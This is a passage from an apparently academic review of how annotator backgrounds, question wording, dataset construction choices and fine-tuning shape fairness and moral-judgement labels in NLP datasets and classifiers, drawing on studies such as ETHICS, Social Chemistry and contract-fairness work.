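For the English-speaking group, the square root is 0.98, so $r_{\text{true}}$ is about 0.77. The next table uses this value for every group, so its "expected" column shows how each group would score if its underlying views matched the labels as well as English speakers' views do. For groups that gave fewer ratings than there were texts, $n$ is 1.

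| Group | Ratings | Internal agreement | Expected correlation | Actual correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 8,289 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Confucian countries | 528 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Baltic countries | 140 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| African-Islamic countries | 316 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Latin American countries | 281 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Black participants | 465 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
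| Non-native English speakers | 2,157 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Noise alone could account for the low scores of Latin American and Black participants. The Latin American score is the only one of the nine regional scores that isn't statistically significant, and it rises to 0.54 when people are grouped by where they live now. The African-Islamic, Confucian and Baltic groups all scored higher than expected. The formula may predict scores that are too low for small groups, whose internal agreement is hard to estimate, but these results don't show that the labels fit those groups badly.

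The gap for non-native English speakers is harder to dismiss, because they gave about seven ratings per text and still scored well below the expected figure. *NLPositionality* is therefore decent evidence that Social Chemistry fits native English speakers better than other people, but weak evidence for any ranking of world regions. The volunteers also chose to do an online experiment in English, so they may agree with the original annotators more than their neighbours would.

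Galarnyk and colleagues asked 11 prompted models and 100 of the original Social Chemistry annotators what share of people would agree with each of 400 rules. Nine models gave answers closest to those of annotators aged 18 to 29, and eight gave answers closest to those of annotators earning $75,000 to $100,000. However, agreement among the annotators themselves was no better than chance on this question (alpha = −0.03), so replacing a few people in a small age or income group could easily have changed that group's most common answer.

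### Whose judgements of fairness?

Social Chemistry is about acceptable behaviour in general, but in *Whose Preferences?*, Agis Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) studied fairness specifically. They recruited 1,000 annotators and showed each of them 20 pairs of similar, often toxic, comments that mentioned different groups, such as two religions. The annotators judged whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment but not the other. The pairs came from a set of 1,500 on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

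Agis Lerner and colleagues report the differences between groups as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. Annotators aged 38 or over had 0.85 times the odds of younger ones of accepting different treatment for the two comments. If 30% of the younger group accepted it, about 27% of the older group would. (The researchers describe the age effect the other way round in their text, but their results table shows this direction.) The ratio was 0.79 for people with only a high school education compared with graduates, and 0.81 for political independents compared with Democrats. Gender, race and LGBTQ+ identity made no significant difference to people's own opinions.

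The researchers also asked each person what the average American would answer, and some of the differences between groups reversed. The odds of predicting that the average American would accept different treatment were 1.27 times as high for older annotators as for younger ones. The gaps between groups therefore depend on how the question is worded as well as on who answers it.

Agis Lerner and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT classifiers on the answers of one group at a time. The data had too few personal opinions for this, so they trained the classifiers on people's guesses about the average American's opinion. The scores below are balanced accuracy, which is the percentage of correct answers for each of the two labels, averaged, so random guessing would score 50%.

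| Classifier trained on | Tested on non-white annotators | Tested on white annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Non-white annotators | 55.6% | 58.1% |
| White annotators | 58.4% | 66.5% |
| All annotators | 57.4% | 64.5% |

The classifier trained on white annotators was better at predicting both groups in the race comparison, and the classifier trained on younger annotators predicted the older group better than the older group's own classifier did. These results are not what we would expect if each classifier had learned its own group's view of fairness, since it should then have done best on that group. The choice of annotators still affected the results, with statistically significant differences between classifiers for gender, race and age. But the classifiers were only a little better than guessing, and Agis Lerner and colleagues could not say why some groups were easier to predict. Possible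 reasons are differences in the amount of data and in agreement within each group.

They also combined the separate classifiers by majority vote, giving each group's classifier equal weight regardless of how many labels the group had supplied. This ensemble did significantly better than the single classifier for 9 of 24 combinations of gender, race, age and politics, and significantly worse for none. Whether it was fairer is less clear, because its score rose by 4.0 points for non-white annotators and 5.4 points for white annotators, which widened the gap between them. The gains may have come only from combining several models, which often improves accuracy.

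### Demographics explain little about individuals

The main objection to the argument is that knowing an annotator's demographic group barely helps predict how that person will label a text. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict individual annotators' ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. Some versions received only the text, while others also received either the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or an ID number that showed only which labels were that annotator's.

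Adding demographics improved predictions for annotators whose other labels were in the training data, but adding each annotator's identification number improved them much more. For new annotators, demographics barely helped. Orlikowski and colleagues found that the gains from demographics came mostly from people with a unique profile, such as the only Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, because the profile worked like an identification number. Predictions for people who shared a common profile did not consistently improve. The model had learned the habits of particular people and almost nothing about groups. This is a poor sign for proposals to use models in place of groups missing from the annotator pool.

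*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reached a similar result through statistical analysis of four datasets of harmful language. The analysis accounted for some annotators being stricter overall and some texts being worse overall. In the two datasets analysed whole, no demographic trait had a clear effect on its own, but some had an effect in combination with other factors. In one dataset, hateful words affected older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators'. In the other, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. Attitudes, including how strongly people valued protecting others from harm, often mattered more than demographics. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) also found that political ideology had the strongest link to how people labelled election posts, though the link was modest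 (0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1).

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, found that no single demographic trait in three datasets explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people labelled the same text. Two annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups, while overall agreement was 63% to 71%. Some of the remaining variation comes from individual annotators answering inconsistently. One study found that they did so about 25% of the time, according to *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement.

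However, Wang, Zhang and colleagues also supply the best reply. They divide an individual's label $y$ into three parts:

$$y = c + \delta + \varepsilon$$

An annotator's label can be written as $c + \delta + \varepsilon$, where $c$ is how people in general see the text, $\delta$ is the shift linked to the annotator's demographic profile, and $\varepsilon$ is everything else about that person's answer. For one annotator, $\varepsilon$ is usually much larger than $\delta$. Averaging over $n$ annotators shrinks the variance of $\varepsilon$ from $\sigma^2$ to $\sigma^2/n$, but it does not shrink a shift that the annotators share. In experiments, giving prompted models the annotators' demographics barely improved predictions of individual labels. When the predictions for each text were averaged, the same information reduced the squared error by about a third, from 0.191 to 0.128 with the better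 of two prompts.

A small difference between groups can change the majority label when a vote is close. Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B would call a certain dismissal unfair. If the groups are equal in size, group membership explains 4% of the variation in people's answers. Two people agree 52% of the time if they are from the same group and 48% of the time if they are from different groups. These figures are close to the ones behind the objection. Yet a large panel drawn from group A would almost always produce the label "unfair", and one drawn from group B would almost always produce "fair".

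The objection is right about individuals, but the make-up of the pool can still change the labels. A modest shift in the pool is likely to change only labels decided by a close vote. In the data that Wang, Zhang and colleagues used, between 40% and 60% of annotators chose the same label for only about 17% of texts. That data concerned offensiveness, and the share could be higher for disputes that people have posted online or taken to court because the answer is unclear.

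### Keeping every annotator's label

The simplest remedy is to publish each annotator's label instead of only the majority label. Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend this, along with details of the annotators' backgrounds and how the researchers recruited them. Anyone could then recount the votes or check whether a group was consistently outvoted, as Prabhakaran and colleagues did with the sentiment data.

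Detailed profiles also put annotators' privacy at risk. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) warns that enough information could make them identifiable, and the unique profiles that Orlikowski and colleagues found show how easily this could happen. Publishing the full record also can't recover views that nobody collected. Many Social Chemistry rules had only one annotator, so the full record for those rules contains just the same label.

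### Training on the full spread of labels

Researchers can also train a classifier on all the labels. If a share $q$ of annotators called a text unfair and the model gives "unfair" a probability $p$, the loss becomes

$$\text{loss} = -\left[q\ln p + (1-q)\ln(1-p)\right]$$

This is lowest when $p = q$. In the promotion example, training on the majority-vote label pushes the model towards a 100% probability of "unfair", while training on the full distribution of labels pushes it towards 70%.

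Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interplay between Human Label Variation and Model Fairness*, tested whether this makes classifiers fairer. One of their two datasets came from Justice Connect, an Australian charity that matches people who need legal help with volunteer lawyers. Practising lawyers had read people's descriptions of their problems and chosen the relevant areas of law. They often disagreed (alpha was 0.454), and discussions with the charity confirmed that many disagreements were legitimate.

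The researchers fine-tuned two models, RoBERTa and OLMo 2, using majority votes and four methods that keep the full spread of labels. They measured fairness by comparing how well a model worked for people inside and outside each group, such as older people or those on low incomes, and dividing the lower score by the higher, so 100% means equal performance. The most successful method repeated each text in the training data once for every lawyer's label. With OLMo 2, it raised the overall score from 64.4% to 70.4% and the fairness score from 62.3% to 72.8%. On the other dataset, which concerned offensive posts, it improved the overall score but made no significant difference to fairness.

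Kurniawan and colleagues varied the weight given to minority opinions to test whether those opinions caused the improvement. They raised each label's vote count to the power $1/\tau$ before converting the counts to probabilities. If three lawyers choose one area of law and a fourth does not, $\tau = 1$ gives the usual 75% and 25%, while $\tau = 0.25$ gives 99% and 1%, which is almost a majority vote. Fairness was low for small values of $\tau$ and highest at $\tau = 1$, so the minority labels seem to have helped.

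These results depend on what counts as fair. Kurniawan and colleagues repeated the comparison with many weightings of the groups and labels. When the weighting gave priority to the worst-served groups in the offensiveness data, majority-vote training was significantly fairer about half the time. The groups in the legal data were made up of people asking for help, not the lawyers who labelled their requests. The study therefore shows that lawyers' dissenting labels can help a model serve clients more equally, but it does not show whether the lawyers as a whole had a skewed view.

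The benefit may not carry over to other tasks. In *To Aggregate or Not to Aggregate. That is the Question* (2024), lawyers highlighted the words in people's descriptions of legal problems that supported their choice of legal area. Models trained on the words that a majority had highlighted did better than models trained on each lawyer's highlighting separately.

Even when training on the full spread of labels improves a model, the minority has little influence over the final verdict. *Jury Learning* (2022) notes that a model trained on everyone's labels still reduces its loss most by predicting the largest group well. In the promotion example, a model that gives "unfair" a probability of 70% for all 100 cases has learned the division perfectly, but if it must choose one label for each case, it will label all of them "unfair".

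### Modelling each annotator

A classifier can instead learn to predict each annotator's labels separately. Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) did this in *Learning Moral Diversity*, using about 35,000 tweets that 23 trained annotators had labelled for five moral themes, including fairness. For each theme, the annotators marked whether a tweet expressed the virtue (such as fairness), the vice (such as cheating) or neither.

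BERT reads the tweet and produces a score for each of the three labels. In the simpler version of the model, an added layer then adjusts the scores with three numbers for each annotator:

$$\text{adjusted scores} = \text{scores from the text} + \text{annotator's biases}$$

Suppose the text alone gives "fairness" a score of 1.0, "cheating" 0 and "neither" 1.2. The model predicts "neither" for an annotator with no biases. For an annotator with a bias of +0.5 towards "fairness", that label's score rises to 1.5, so the model predicts "fairness" instead. The more complex version gives each annotator separate weights for the features of the text, so it can also learn that a person reacts unusually to certain kinds of tweet.

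Ordinary fine-tuned BERT had a macro-F1 of 62.6% when predicting individual labels, compared with 66.8% for the simpler version and 72.8% for the complex one. Fairness had the smallest gain of the five themes, from 69.7% to 74.9%, while purity rose from 56.3% to 72.9%. This is some evidence that annotators differ less in recognising talk of fairness than in recognising talk of purity, but it gives little indication of how much they would differ over whether a particular act was fair.

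To predict the combined label for each tweet, Ren and colleagues averaged the complex model's predictions for all 23 annotators, including those who had never labelled tweets on the tweet's topic. This did considerably worse than ordinary BERT. They acknowledge that many applications need a single answer and that they have no good way to produce one. As a compromise, *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) proposes grouping annotators by how often they agree and modelling each cluster. This avoids relying on demographics, but someone must still decide how much weight to give each cluster.

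It is also unclear what the annotator's numbers represent. Ren's *Quantifying Annotator Reliability in Moral Classification of Texts*, an earlier version of the project presented in late 2025, treated similar numbers as measures of how reliably each person reported a hidden true label. The 2026 paper treats them as moral perspectives. A person who rarely marks tweets as about fairness may be careless or may have a narrower idea of fairness, and the numbers would look the same in both cases. Ren and colleagues had no information about the annotators' politics or moral values, which might have helped distinguish the two.

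*Jury Learning* makes the choice of whose view should prevail explicit. The person using the classifier chooses the make-up of a jury, and the model predicts how its members would vote. In the promotion example, a jury of seven people who favour performance and three who favour loyalty would call the decision unfair, and reversing the numbers would reverse the verdict. *When the Majority is Wrong* adds that such predictions can wrongly suggest that everyone in a group thinks alike, and should not replace recruiting more annotators from that group.

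The right choice of annotators depends on what the label is supposed to mean. Labels in ETHICS are meant to show whether ordinary people would find a claim reasonable, so the majority view of a representative sample is a sensible label, and the main worry is whether the sample is representative. If the label is supposed to show whether a contract term is legally unfair, a larger or more varied group of annotators can still be wrong about the law.

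## How dataset creators' choices shape the labels

A dataset's creators decide which texts to collect, what to ask annotators about them, which ones to drop and what to call the answers. These choices can affect the labels even if the annotators are a perfect sample of the public. Suppose a school wants software that checks outfits against its dress code, which bans short skirts. The developers could ask annotators whether the skirt in each photograph is short, then have the software apply the rule. Or they could show annotators the rule and ask whether the outfit breaks it. People answer these two questions differently, even though both should logically produce the same labels.

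### Judging facts and judging violations

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, made up four codes of conduct, each of which prohibited three things:

- The dress code banned outfits that showed a lot of skin, carried text or images, or included short shorts or a short skirt.
- The school meal policy ruled out meals with a lot of sugar, a lot of fried food, or less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables.
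- The apartment building refused dogs that were large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking.
- The discussion forum banned comments that were obscene, threatening, or negative about characteristics such as race or religion.

The researchers chose 2,000 photographs for each of the first three codes and 2,000 real comments for the forum, then recruited Mechanical Turk workers and divided them into groups. In the "descriptive" condition, workers never saw the rule. They only answered whether each of the three features was present, and the researchers counted any yes as a violation. In the "normative" condition, workers read the rule, decided whether the item broke it, and ticked the features that justified their answer. Twenty people labelled each item in each condition.

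The factual questions produced more violations under all four codes. The average gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points for clothes and comments. A 20-point gap can reverse a label decided by majority vote. If 12 of 20 people call a spaniel large, but only 8 of another 20 say it breaks a rule against large dogs, the same photograph is a violation in the first dataset but not in the second.

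Balagopalan and colleagues also tested each item separately. The two conditions gave significantly different labels for 37.8% of the meals, and for 63% of the meals whose features were in dispute. The figure for comments was only 3.5%, and a test at the usual 5% threshold can flag that many items by chance. The evidence that the question matters for text therefore comes from the small average shift across all 2,000 comments, not from clear reversals on particular comments.

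Part of the gap could come from how the researchers combined the answers. A worker who answers three factual questions has three chances to say yes by mistake. If each mistake has a probability of 5%, an item with none of the features will count as a violation 14% of the time. But the gap also appeared in 11 of the 12 individual features, which workers who had read the rule were less likely to mark as present.

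Context could also explain the difference, because workers who read the rule also knew the setting, and an outfit that seems revealing at the office may not seem so at a party. The researchers therefore ran a third condition, which kept the factual questions but described the setting, for example by saying that the clothes should be suitable for an office or school. The labels still differed from the normative ones on average. For comments, adding context widened the difference, and the share of comments with significantly different labels rose to about 10%.

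Balagopalan and colleagues ran two more checks on part of the data. They varied whether workers were asked if an item complied with a rule or if it violated the rule, and whether workers judged the features before or after giving a verdict. Neither change made a significant difference, but these checks are less conclusive because a smaller sample can miss a modest effect.

The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could hurt someone. Calling a medium-sized dog large is only a poor description, but saying that it breaks the rule could cost its owner an apartment. Decision theory offers a simple way to express this. Let $p$ be a worker's confidence that the dog is large, $c_{FP}$ the cost of wrongly finding a violation and $c_{FN}$ the cost of missing one. The worker should find a violation only if

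$$p > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold for answering yes is 50%. If wrongly finding a violation is twice as bad as missing one, the threshold is 67%. A worker who is 60% sure that the dog is large would then answer "yes, it is large" and "no, it does not break the rule" without being confused about the dog. This explanation fits the results, but Balagopalan and colleagues did not test it.

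### What factual labels do to a model

To test whether the gap also appears in models trained on these labels, the researchers fine-tuned ResNet-50, an image model, on the photographs and ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, on the comments. They trained each model once with descriptive labels and once with normative labels, then tested both versions on new items with normative labels. The versions trained on descriptive labels were less accurate under all four codes and wrongly predicted violations more often.

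The average loss of accuracy was about the same as from adding 20% to 40% label noise to the training data or removing 50% to 95% of it. For comments, switching from descriptive to normative labels raised ALBERT's accuracy by 5.5%, while replacing ALBERT with the larger BERT and keeping the descriptive labels raised accuracy by only 2.1%. However, results for comments varied a lot between training runs, and the statistical significance of the difference depended on the test. The evidence is weaker for text, the only input relevant to language-model classifiers, than for photographs of meals and dogs.

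The comparison also assumes that the direct verdict is the right answer. A model trained on normative labels has an advantage when the test uses normative labels too, and the ranking might well have reversed if the researchers had scored both versions against factual labels. Balagopalan and colleagues reply that such systems exist to reproduce the judgements people would make, so a direct verdict is the natural target. This is convincing for a forum whose software is meant to act as its moderators would, but less so where people judge too leniently, as might happen if restaurant inspectors routinely overlooked dirty kitchens.

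The researchers doubt that asking factual questions leaves less room for prejudice, because apparently factual measures can also be biased. COMPAS, for example, was meant to predict reoffending, but its developers trained it on rearrests, which also depend on whom the police choose to arrest.

### Asking for the judgement that is wanted

As a remedy, Balagopalan and colleagues propose asking annotators for the same judgement that the model will have to make. If that is too expensive for the training data, they recommend at least testing the model on such labels. They also want developers to publish the wording of the question and to warn users when a model learned from factual labels.

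Judgements about simple rules cost little to collect. Workers received about $23,800 for roughly 480,000 sets of answers, or 5 cents each. Judgements about the fairness of a contract or a dismissal would cost far more, because they need people who know the law or the workplace. Buying a few hundred direct verdicts for testing would be a sensible first step, since they would show how large the gap is before anyone pays to relabel a whole training set.

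The experiment gives only a rough idea of how much the remedy would help elsewhere. All 3,373 participants were Mechanical Turk workers in the United States or Canada with approval ratings above 98%, and Balagopalan and colleagues acknowledge that such workers may vary less in their judgements than other people. The rules were imaginary, so the judgements had no real consequences. The researchers also picked items in which at least one banned feature was arguably present, and the gap would probably be smaller in an ordinary sample with many obvious cases.

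The remedy also works only if the dataset's creators know which judgement they want, and a better sample would not remove that limit. Röttger and colleagues drew a related distinction in 2022. They called a dataset "descriptive" if annotators are encouraged to apply their own beliefs about what is hateful, and "prescriptive" if annotators are taught to apply one set of guidelines. Balagopalan and colleagues would call both kinds descriptive, because the annotators decide whether a comment is hateful, not whether it breaks a rule. Readers can therefore see the word "descriptive" in a dataset's documentation and still be unsure what the annotators had to decide.

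### How the creators of ETHICS chose its items

The justice part of ETHICS reflects several decisions its creators made before any annotator voted. It includes claims about what people deserve and items about impartiality. For the impartiality items, workers described how a character usually treats someone, then wrote two reasonable and two unreasonable explanations for treating that person differently. For example, if Ana usually drives her neighbour to work, "my neighbour has bought a car" would be a reasonable explanation for stopping, and "my neighbour wore a blue shirt" would be an unreasonable one.

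The instructions asked for two reasonable and two unreasonable explanations, so about half the explanations are unreasonable. This proportion doesn't reflect how often people give bad reasons in real life, but a model fine-tuned on the data will learn it as the base rate. The label also starts with the writer, who deliberately writes an unreasonable explanation, and the other workers only confirm or reject that label. Few writers would produce a borderline case under these instructions.

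Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately excluded moral dilemmas and assumed normal circumstances throughout, so "I broke into a building" counts as wrong even though a firefighter might have to do it. They collected the data from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain. After the four-out-of-five vote, they checked the ordinary test items again for consensus. As a result, a model's score on the justice test shows almost nothing about how it handles claims that people dispute.

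Hendrycks and colleagues examined disputed cases in another part of ETHICS, on commonsense morality. They collected about 1,000 Reddit posts on which votes were split roughly evenly, then checked whether fine-tuned models were less certain about these than about clear-cut posts. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen disputed post gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen clear one, so guessing would give 50%. Three models scored 56%, 58% and 69%. Models trained on cases where people agreed were therefore poor at detecting disagreement, and would often classify posts with high confidence where people were divided.

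The choice of topics can also make a dataset look more universal than it is. As a check on cultural differences, ten workers in India relabelled each short story in the commonsense test set, and their majority vote matched the reference label 93.9% of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that many of the mismatches came from idioms and misunderstandings. The high agreement is unsurprising, because the writers had been told to avoid divisive subjects such as mercy killing and the stories had already passed a vote. Nobody ran the same check on the justice part of the dataset.

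A French dataset, *HISTOIRESMORALES* (Leteno, Proskurina and colleagues, 2025), had a similar result. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to translate 12,000 short stories from an English collection called Moral Stories and adapt details such as names and currency. Each story illustrates a norm, for example that it is hurtful not to answer a parent's phone calls. Four French annotators checked 500 of the norms and accepted 98%, though a norm counted as accepted even if one of them objected. The researchers acknowledge that the stories leave out subjects on which France and the United States differ strongly, such as carrying weapons. The 98% therefore measures agreement only on the subjects that someone chose to include. If a French user asked about guns, a model trained on these stories would give a verdict that no French annotator had checked.

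### From "reasonable" to "fair"

Renaming a label can change its meaning even if the annotations stay the same. In *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026) took 550 first-person sentences from the justice part of ETHICS and renamed "reasonable" as "fair" and "unreasonable" as "unfair". They wanted a slightly broader idea of justice, centred on perceived fairness, and thought readers might confuse "reasonable" with "rational". They kept the original annotations, so no annotator judged whether the sentences were fair.

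In ETHICS, a claim is "reasonable" if most people could see why someone would make it. A clerk with twenty years' service might say, "I deserve the promotion because I have been here longest." Most people could see why, but many would think it unfair to promote the clerk over a better colleague. Changing the label from "reasonable" to "fair" therefore turns a judgement that the claim is understandable into an endorsement of it.

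The mismatch can also go the other way, when a bad argument is labelled "unfair". One sentence that now has this label is "I deserve a pet from my parents because I am not responsible." The claim is unreasonable because the reason counts against it, but it is hard to say who suffers an injustice.

Fernandes and colleagues prompted nine models to classify the sentences as fair or unfair. The models' accuracy, averaged over 27 rewordings of each sentence, ranged from 52.7% to 76.0%. Most models made far more mistakes on sentences labelled "unfair", which they often called "fair". Some of these answers may be wrong, while others may be sensible answers to a question the original annotators never considered. Only new labels could separate the two. This uncertainty affects the accuracy figures much more than the study's main comparison, which tests whether a model changes its verdict when the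 wording changes and needs no reference label.

### Verdicts from forum votes

Researchers who take labels from Reddit do not write the question, and readers may not be answering it when they vote. Alhassan and colleagues point out that an upvote is supposed to mean that a comment contributes to the discussion, but that some people vote for other reasons. A funny comment could get more votes than a more careful one, and the dataset would then record the funny comment's verdict as the crowd's moral judgement.

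Researchers still decide how to turn the votes into labels. Alhassan and colleagues gave each post the verdict of its top-voted comment, regardless of how much other voters disagreed. Hendrycks and colleagues, who used the same forum for the longer stories in the commonsense part of ETHICS, added up the votes for all comments that gave a clear verdict. They kept a post only if it had at least 100 votes and at least 95% of them agreed. If 60% of voters blamed the poster and the top comment did too, the post would be an example of bad behaviour in Alhassan and colleagues' dataset but would be left out of the main ETHICS data. Alhassan and colleagues suggest that future models could predict each verdict's share of the vote instead.

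They also removed posts with low scores, to make sure each remaining post had received some attention. But a post's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, so this filter can remove posts that many people read and disliked. If readers tend to downvote people who have behaved badly, the filter will remove a larger share of the posts whose authors were at fault than of the other posts.

After cleaning, about 110,000 posts remained, and the verdict for 78% of them was that the poster was not at fault. The fine-tuned models learned little beyond this imbalance. All four models that Alhassan and colleagues trained on the full collection had an accuracy of 78%, the same as always predicting that the poster was not at fault. BERT identified only 203 of the 6,026 at-fault posts in its test set, and two of the other models identified none.

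Alhassan and colleagues then built two balanced datasets, one of posts up to 512 words long and one of longer posts. Each had about 24,000 posts per verdict. The model RoBERTa reached 87% accuracy on the longer posts, which the researchers attribute to more regular patterns in long texts.

The way they balanced the data suggests a simpler explanation for RoBERTa's score, which may depend on post length and have little to do with moral judgement. The whole collection has only 24,105 at-fault posts, so nearly all of them must be in both balanced datasets, whatever their length. Apparently, the length limits applied only to the not-at-fault posts. In the dataset of longer posts, any post of 512 words or fewer would then be an at-fault post. About three-quarters of all posts are that short, so a program that used only length would identify about 75% of the at-fault posts, misclassify none of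 the others and have an accuracy of about 87%. RoBERTa identified 75% of the at-fault posts and misclassified 1% of the others. A model that had learned this shortcut would classify people in real disputes as at fault because their accounts were short.

### Two meanings of an unfair contract

The law defines "unfair" for contracts, but its definition differs from the everyday one. European Union consumer law treats a standard term as unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance between the parties' rights and obligations that harms the consumer. Lippi and colleagues introduced CLAUDETTE in 2019 to find potentially unfair clauses in online terms of service. Given the sentence "the boy will hit the girl", CLAUDETTE found nothing unfair. This is correct for the tool's purpose, since the sentence gives no company an advantage over a consumer, but anyone who took "unfair"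 in its everyday sense would consider it an obvious mistake.

*Towards Mitigating Perceived Unfairness in Contracts from a Non-Legal Stakeholder's Perspective* (Singhal, Anish and colleagues, 2023) covers contracts between businesses and defines unfairness differently. The researchers asked 15 people who carry out such contracts, including engineers and project managers, what makes a clause unfair. Eleven described an imbalance in rights or obligations, much as consumer law does. Nine also mentioned vague language. If a contract demands "appropriate" security, for example, a supplier may do the work in good faith and still be accused of breaking the agreement.

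Three company lawyers accepted most of these ideas but disagreed about vagueness. They said that contracts are ambiguous on purpose, to keep them flexible, and that the parties can clarify the details before work begins. Singhal and colleagues sided with the people who carry out the contracts and labelled sentences with a risky ambiguity "potentially unfair", sentences with a direct imbalance "clearly unfair" and the rest "fair".

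Singhal and colleagues left two other parts of their written definition of a fair sentence out of the classification because they thought that language models could not yet assess them. Six people had mentioned the first, details specific to a project, such as unrealistic deadlines for perishable goods. Four had mentioned the second, that a contract should not discriminate against anyone. A clause that disadvantaged workers of a particular religion could therefore get the label "fair" if its wording was precise and it treated the two companies equally.

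Four employees of a supplier, none of them lawyers, labelled 1,200 sentences from 45 expired contracts. Two people judged each sentence and a third settled disagreements. Agreement between annotators (Cohen's kappa) was 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is reasonably good for a question about fairness, but the annotators worked from detailed guidelines. Under one of them, any sentence that creates neither a right nor an obligation is fair, which would include "the boy will hit the girl".

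The creators also used ChatGPT to write more examples of the rarest category, "clearly unfair", which had only 34 of the 600 training sentences. After two annotators checked the results, the creators added 145 sentences, which made up 81% of the category. These covered six types of clause that the creators had specified, such as one-sided termination. The additions helped BERT recognise clearly unfair sentences, raising its F1 score for that label from 0.25 to 0.51. They also tied the meaning of "clearly unfair" more closely to the types of clause in the prompts.

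The best version of BERT, which was also trained on its own confident predictions for unlabelled sentences, reportedly reached 84% accuracy. Its F1 score for "clearly unfair" was only 0.58, and it found about 15 of the 26 such sentences in the test set. The 84% may also be too high. Singhal and colleagues used the test set to decide when to stop training, and the recall figures they report for the three labels imply an accuracy of about 81%. The same calculation gives about 80% for Vicuna, the best prompted model, rather than the reported 75.4%, which would mean fine-tuning had almost no advantage over prompting.

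### What a single score could mean

A researcher could easily combine such datasets into one fairness benchmark, but the average score would mix three different measures. A model that scored 84% on the business contracts, 76% on the renamed ETHICS sentences and 87% on the Reddit posts would average 82%. The first score measures how well the model predicts the judgments of a supplier's employees, the second how well it predicts workers' judgments of whether a claim makes sense, and the third how well it predicts a forum's favourite comment. The model could raise its average by learning more about what Reddit users like while getting worse at contracts.

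The definitions can conflict on the same text. In Singhal and colleagues' test set, 99 of 360 sentences are labelled "potentially unfair" because they are ambiguous. Suppose lawyers relabelled all 99 as "fair", in line with the three company lawyers' objection, and left the other labels alone. A model that matched the employees perfectly would then score 72.5% against the lawyers' labels. Training it to do better on one set of labels would make it worse on the other, and neither score would measure who was right about vague clauses.

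If researchers fine-tune the same model separately on each of several datasets, its average score shows how well that type of model learns whatever standard its trainers choose. This helps in choosing a model to train, but not in deciding whether to trust its verdicts. A tenants' group that wants to check leases, for example, needs to know how well a classifier matches judgements about leases under the law that protects tenants.

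## How fine-tuning passes bias from data to model

If annotators tend to misjudge a certain kind of complaint, the words typical of those complaints help predict the labels, and a model learns to use them during fine-tuning. Occasional mistakes do less harm because nothing in the text predicts them. A model can also have biases from pre-training, and researchers disagree about how much these matter after fine-tuning.

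### Random and predictable errors

*On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual training objective, cross-entropy, as the sum of the losses on all the training texts. Suppose a training set contains many complaints that the model cannot tell apart, and annotators labelled a share $q$ of them "unfair". The loss is lowest when the model gives "unfair" a probability of $q$ for each of these complaints. The same is true of training on the full spread of annotators' labels, but here each complaint has only one label, and the model learns the average from many similar texts.

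Now suppose 1,000 such complaints all describe unfair treatment, but annotators press the wrong key 10% of the time. The model learns to give "unfair" a probability of about 90%. It is less confident than it should be, but it still labels all 1,000 complaints correctly, including the 100 that annotators mislabeled.

Averaging works less well for rare kinds of complaint. If only five training examples concern wheelchair access and annotators mislabel 20% of examples at random, there is a 6% chance that most of the five labels are wrong. With 50 examples, the chance is close to zero. Random errors can therefore harm small groups more than large ones.

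Labelling errors do not average out when the text predicts them. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 unfair complaints mention childcare, and annotators, who have little sympathy with these, label 60% of them "fair". They mislabel only 5% of the other 800. A model that ignored childcare would give every complaint an 84% probability of being unfair, with an average loss of 0.44. A model that used the mention of childcare would give those 200 complaints a 40% probability and the rest 95%, with an average loss of 0.29. Training favours the second model because it predicts the recorded labels better.

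Converting the classifier's probability into a verdict makes the bias worse. A classifier usually answers "unfair" only if the probability of "unfair" is above 0.5. The annotators wrongly labelled 120 of the 200 childcare complaints "fair", so a classifier that learns this 60/40 split gives each complaint a 0.4 probability of being unfair and wrongly calls all 200 "fair".

### Associations from pre-training

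The associations a model learns in pre-training are a second source of bias. They are easiest to see in word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, or vector. Words that people use in similar contexts have similar vectors.

Izzidien (2022), in *Word vector embeddings hold social ontological relations capable of reflecting meaningful fairness assessments*, used embeddings to judge verbs without any labelled training examples. The method combines four contrasts into one "fairness vector": responsibility and irresponsibility, gain and loss, reward and sanction, and joy and pain. It then measures how closely a verb's vector $v$ points in the same direction as the fairness vector $f$:

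$$\cos(v,f) = \frac{v\cdot f}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert f\rVert}$$

A score of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. "Thank" belongs on the fair side and "insult" on the unfair side. The method can separate such words because people write differently about the acts they describe. But it gives a verb the same vector in every sentence, so it cannot distinguish fining a driver who sped from fining one who didn't.

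*Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır, 2022) reports that Schramowski and colleagues found a "moral direction" in models such as BERT and GPT-3, and that a phrase's position along it matched people's ratings of how acceptable the action was. Fine-tuning can work with few examples partly because the model already has a rough ordering of good and bad acts.

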